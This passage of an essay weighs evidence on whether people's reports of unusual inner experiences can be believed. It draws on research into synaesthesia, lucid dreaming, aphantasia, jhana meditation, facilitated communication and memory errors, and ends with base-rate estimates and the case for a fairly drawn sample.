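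Computers have not done much better. In *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026) reviewed 25 years of programs that classify written or transcribed statements as truthful or deceptive. They found an average accuracy of 74.4%, which large language models had not raised. Only about 12% of the reports they reviewed used statements whose truth the researchers could fully verify, so people who study lies often have the same problem as outsiders.

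Judging reports by their detail is also risky for inner states, which honest people may describe vaguely. Levine (2022), in *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, mentions that he has no visual memory and so could not give a visually detailed account of something he had really seen. He advises interviewers to ignore a speaker's manner, find out the circumstances first, and then check what the speaker says against them. This is good advice for an alibi, but it is little use for a report of private bliss until somebody finds a fact to check the report against.

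### Seeing letters in colour

Researchers found testable facts about synaesthesia, in which one kind of experience sets off another, so that the letter J may always look pale blue. Ramachandran and Hubbard (2001), in *Synaesthesia*, listed explanations they had heard from colleagues, including a wish for attention, childhood memories of coloured fridge magnets, loose metaphor and drugs. They replied that people who wanted attention would talk about their colours, whereas many synaesthetes had assumed that everyone saw such colours, or had kept quiet for years after other children laughed at them.

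The first good test of synaesthesia measured consistency. Simon Baron-Cohen and his colleagues asked nine synaesthetes for the colours of 130 words, then asked them again a year later without warning. Their answers matched 92.3% of the time. People without synaesthesia matched only 37.6% of the time, even though they were retested after just a week and knew the second test was coming. This rules out invention on the spot, but Ramachandran and Hubbard pointed out that well-rehearsed memories could produce the same result.

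They therefore designed a test that would be hard to fake. For one second, they showed people a screen of black digits, some of which formed a hidden shape, such as a triangle of 2s among 5s. The 2s and 5s were mirror images, so most people struggled to find the triangle. Someone who saw the 2s in red and the 5s in green should find it more easily. Two synaesthetes picked the right shape out of four 81% of the time, compared with 59% for the other participants.

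Later researchers had mixed results, and one group found no advantage among 13 synaesthetes. Ward, Jonas and colleagues (2009), in *Grapheme-colour synaesthesia improves detection of embedded shapes*, tried again with 36 synaesthetes and 36 other people. The synaesthetes scored 41.4% and the others 31.5%, against 25% for guessing. The researchers also asked the synaesthetes what they had seen on each trial, after assuring them that seeing no colours was fine. The most common answer was that they had seen none on any trial. Those who saw colours typically saw them on about a third of the figures. The five who saw them on at least half scored 62%, but even they said that the colours appeared bit by bit.

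The tests confirmed that synaesthetes differ from other people and that their colours can help them see, but not the most striking description, in which a red triangle stands out immediately against a green background. Someone who believed synaesthetes in 1990 would have been right about the condition but might have had an exaggerated idea of what it was like.

### Signals from sleeping dreamers

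Lucid dreamers say they know they are dreaming while they dream. In 1959 the philosopher Norman Malcolm argued that nobody could make such a judgement while sound asleep, and many sleep researchers later thought the dreamers had briefly woken up. Keith Hearne, a psychologist at the University of Hull, tested the claim using eye movements, because the eyes still move in REM sleep, when most vivid dreams occur and most of the body's muscles are paralysed. He agreed a signal of left and right eye movements with Alan Worsley, a practised lucid dreamer, and in April 1975 Worsley made the signal while recordings showed that he was in REM sleep.

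Stephen LaBerge independently did the same at Stanford a few years later. In his 1981 study, five people reported on waking 30 lucid dreams in which they had signalled. A judge who did not know when the reports were made compared them with the recordings and found the signal at the right moment in 24 cases.

Konkoly, Appel and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time dialogue between experimenters and dreamers during REM sleep*, went further and asked dreamers questions. Four laboratories tested 36 people. According to Northwestern University (2021), the researchers explained the method before the participants went to sleep, and some participants practised with beeps or lights. The researchers then put simple sums and yes-or-no questions to the sleepers, who answered by moving their eyes or tensing facial muscles. Asked for eight minus six, one dreamer moved his eyes left and right twice. In 158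 attempts, there were 29 correct answers, all from six people, and 5 wrong ones. Most of the other questions got no response.

These lucid dreaming experiments confirmed that someone can be asleep and know it, which doubters had denied. A dreamer's claim that he flew over a city is harder to check, because the recordings show when he signalled but not what he saw. Asking him questions during the dream at least reduces the risk that he will misremember it after waking.

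### People who say they have no mental images

Some people say they cannot picture anything. The neurologist Adam Zeman and his colleagues named this aphantasia in 2015. A sceptic could suspect that these people have ordinary images but describe them more modestly than others do.

In 2022 Lachlan Kay, Joel Pearson and two colleagues tested people's reports of their mental imagery by measuring their pupils, which narrow in bright light and narrow slightly when someone imagines a bright object. Participants looked at bright or dark triangles and then imagined them. The 42 people from the general population had smaller pupils when imagining bright triangles than when imagining dark ones, and the difference was larger in those who described more vivid images. The 18 people with aphantasia, who report little or no mental imagery, showed no such difference, although their pupils reacted to real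 triangles.

The second group's pupils were wider when they tried to imagine four triangles than when they tried to imagine one. Pupils widen with mental effort, which suggests the group was trying. Few people can control their pupils at will, so this is good evidence that most of the group had been describing themselves accurately. It is weaker evidence about any one member, because pupils vary a good deal.

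In 2025 Shuai Chang, Pearson and others reported that they could tell from scans of the visual part of the brain which pattern people with aphantasia were trying to imagine, though the brain activity differed from that during ordinary seeing. A person's brain can therefore hold information about an image even when, as far as he can tell, he isn't picturing anything.

### What brain scans show about jhana

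This suggests that a brain scan may not settle Nick Cammarata's claim. Hagerty and colleagues recorded a prompt change in one meditator's brain activity when the meditator entered jhana. In a case study published in 2023, Winson Yang and colleagues scanned another experienced meditator for about four hours over 27 runs, and he rated his experience straight after each run. Activity in several parts of his brain differed from activity during ordinary mental tasks, and some of it rose and fell with his ratings of qualities such as attention.

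The scans confirm that the two meditators do something unusual with their minds, so they probably weren't just sitting still and making up their reports. Whether jhana is better than sex remains unconfirmed, because nobody knows how to convert brain activity into amounts of pleasure.

People's behavior could help, because someone who has found a great pleasure usually goes back to it. But Cammarata also said that jhana was not addictive, so if he seldom practiced it, he could say he had predicted this. A fairer test would be to offer experienced meditators a choice between an hour of jhana and other things they enjoy, after agreeing on what each choice would show.

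### Reports that failed

Other reports proved false when tested. The worst case is probably facilitated communication, which began in Australia in the 1970s and spread through the United States from about 1990. A helper supported the hand or arm of a person who could not speak, often someone with autism, over a keyboard. People whom doctors had considered severely disabled seemed to type fluent sentences. The helpers said they only steadied the hand and did not choose the letters.

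In the early 1990s a 16-year-old girl in Maine, typing with a helper, appeared to accuse members of her family of sexual abuse. Howard Shane, a speech specialist in Boston, showed the girl and her helper pictures that the other could not see. When the girl saw a key and the helper saw a cup, the girl's hand typed "cup". In 1993 Douglas Wheeler and his colleagues published a similar test of 12 people with autism and nine helpers in New York State. Nobody typed the right name for a picture unless the helper had seen it too. They often typed the name of a picture that only the helper had seen, which showed that the words came from the helpers.

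The girl's helper, Janyce Boynton, had not been lying. She accepted the result and later campaigned against the method. In 2003 the psychologist Daniel Wegner and his colleagues reproduced the illusion with ordinary volunteers. Each volunteer rested their fingers on a partner's, tried to sense the partner's slight movements, and pressed keys to answer questions. The partner worked for the experimenters and had heard no questions. The volunteers answered most of the easy questions correctly, which they could only have done from their own knowledge, but they gave the partner more than a third of the credit.

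Other reports were right about the symptoms but wrong about their cause. Some people say that mobile phones and power lines give them headaches and other symptoms. In 2005 James Rubin and his colleagues reviewed 31 experiments, with 725 such people, in which neither the participants nor the staff knew when the electromagnetic field was on. In 24 experiments there was no sign that participants could detect the field or that it caused their symptoms. The other seven had some positive results, but none was convincing. The same researchers had failed to repeat two of them, three looked like statistical errors, and the last two contradicted each other. Many of the participants did feel ill during the experiments, including when the field was off.

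### Honest mistakes about one's own mind

Boynton was wrong even about whether she was moving her own hand. A report can be true, a lie, or an honest mistake like hers. If 60% of the reports of some state were true, 10% were lies and 30% were honest mistakes, a report that passed a perfect lie detector would still be only 67% likely to be true.

Scott Alexander defended inner reports by arguing that a person can be wrong about the world, or about his body, but not about how things feel to him. On Astral Codex Ten he admitted that this defence is "kind of tautological", since he can apply it to any example. But he would not believe a man who came back from a psychedelic trip and said he had seen seven-dimensional objects. He would not think the man was lying, but thought it more likely that he had seen wavy lines and felt sure they had seven dimensions.

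Some honest mistakes are mistakes of memory. People who survive accidents often say that time slowed down. Chess Stetson, Matthew Fiesta and David Eagleman tested this in 2007 by dropping volunteers 31 metres into a net. Each wore a wrist display whose digits flickered slightly too fast to read. If time had slowed, the volunteers should have been able to read the digits, but they could not. Afterwards they judged that their own fall had lasted 36% longer than other people's, so the fall apparently seemed long only when they looked back on it.

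Pain is subject to the same kind of error. In 1996 Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman published a study in which patients rated their pain every minute during a colonoscopy. The patients' later judgements of the whole procedure depended mostly on its worst moment and its last few minutes, and hardly at all on how long it had lasted. Cammarata's comparison of jhana with sex also depends on memories of both.

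People can be wrong about experiences they have every night. In 1942 a researcher asked 277 American students about their dreams, and about 71% said that they rarely or never saw colours in them. When the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel asked students the same question some 60 years later, only about 18% said so. No one had a motive to lie, and both groups answered with confidence. Black-and-white films might have made people dream in colour less often, but Schwitzgebel thinks it more likely that many people have been wrong about what their dreams look like.

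People are most likely to make mistakes like these when they describe an experience from memory, explain what caused it, or compare it with something else. A report of a current feeling, such as "I feel happy now", is much less likely to be wrong.

### What rate the cases support

Synaesthesia, lucid dreaming and aphantasia all turned out to be real, but a particular person who reports one of them may not have it. A doctor or reader usually needs to know whether that person does. The best evidence on this comes from synaesthesia, because researchers have tested ordinary people who had not volunteered for a study of it.

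In *Validating a standardised test battery for synesthesia*, Carmichael, Down and colleagues (2015) had students recruit 2,847 people by approaching individuals chosen in advance, without advertising or telling them what the study was about. In an online test, 140 people reported that letters or digits made them experience colours. They then saw each letter or digit three times, in random order, and picked its colour each time from a palette of more than 16 million. Only people who chose nearly the same colours each time passed. Carmichael and colleagues also applied a looser pass mark that other researchers had proposed.

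| Pass mark | People who passed, out of 140 | Share of reports confirmed | Share of everyone else who reported colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34 | 24% | 3.8% |
| Looser | 69 | 49% | 2.6% |

So between a quarter and a half of the reports held up. Sixteen of the 140 people picked too few colours to be scored. Carmichael and colleagues called the other 90 who missed the original pass mark "malingerers". That is harsh, since some may have misunderstood the question or had a weak and changeable form of synaesthesia.

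The last column shows how often people report an inner state they do not have, a figure that Alexander and Resident Contrarian lacked when they argued about strange inner states. With a 10% prior, Cammarata's claim of bliss was about 85% likely at a false-report rate of 1% and about 18% likely at a rate of 25%. The rates in the table make it roughly 60% to 70% likely. This is only a rough guide, because ticking a box about coloured letters is different from publicly claiming to feel bliss. People who come forward may have stronger experiences than average, as Carmichael and colleagues suspect of synaesthetes who contact researchers, or they may have more to gain from attention.

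The same data show that both accepting and doubting reports can lead to large errors. Counting every report would have put the share of people with coloured letters or digits at 4.9%, about two to four times too high. But *Synaesthesia* (2006), an earlier study that also avoided volunteers, notes that the conventional figure for all kinds of synaesthesia was 0.05%, at least 24 times too low.

### Drawing a fair sample

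People who argue for trusting such reports tend to cite synaesthesia and lucid dreaming because these were confirmed, and people who argue for doubt cite facilitated communication because it failed, so neither set of examples is a random sample. Researchers are also more likely to find a test for a real state, since it may leave traces in the body. If 30 of 100 kinds of strange inner report are accurate, and researchers find a test for 40% of the accurate kinds and 10% of the others, they will confirm 12 kinds and refute 7. Someone who looked only at the tested kinds would put the share of accurate ones at 63% instead of 30%.

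It is unclear which reports count as doubted, because whether people doubt a report can depend on who passes it on. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander wrote that pain in an amputated arm is at least as weird as the other experiences he defended, but that everyone seems to accept it, perhaps because most people first heard of it from scientists.

A fair sample of reports would have to be listed before anyone knew the results. Researchers could ask several thousand randomly chosen adults about unusual experiences, then pick 40 kinds of experience at random from the answers, including dull and unpromising ones. Before each test, they would agree with people who reported the experience on what result would count against it. Scorers would not know who had made the report. In 2015, a large group of psychologists did something similar for their field's findings, repeating 100 experiments from three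 journals under rules that limited which ones they could pick. About 97% of the original experiments had given statistically significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did.

Some of the 40 experiences would have no test, but the researchers should still count them. If 15 passed, 5 failed and 20 could not be tested, the share of accurate kinds would be between 38% and 88%. Leaving out the untested ones would give 75%, which looks more precise but assumes that untested reports are accurate as often as tested ones.
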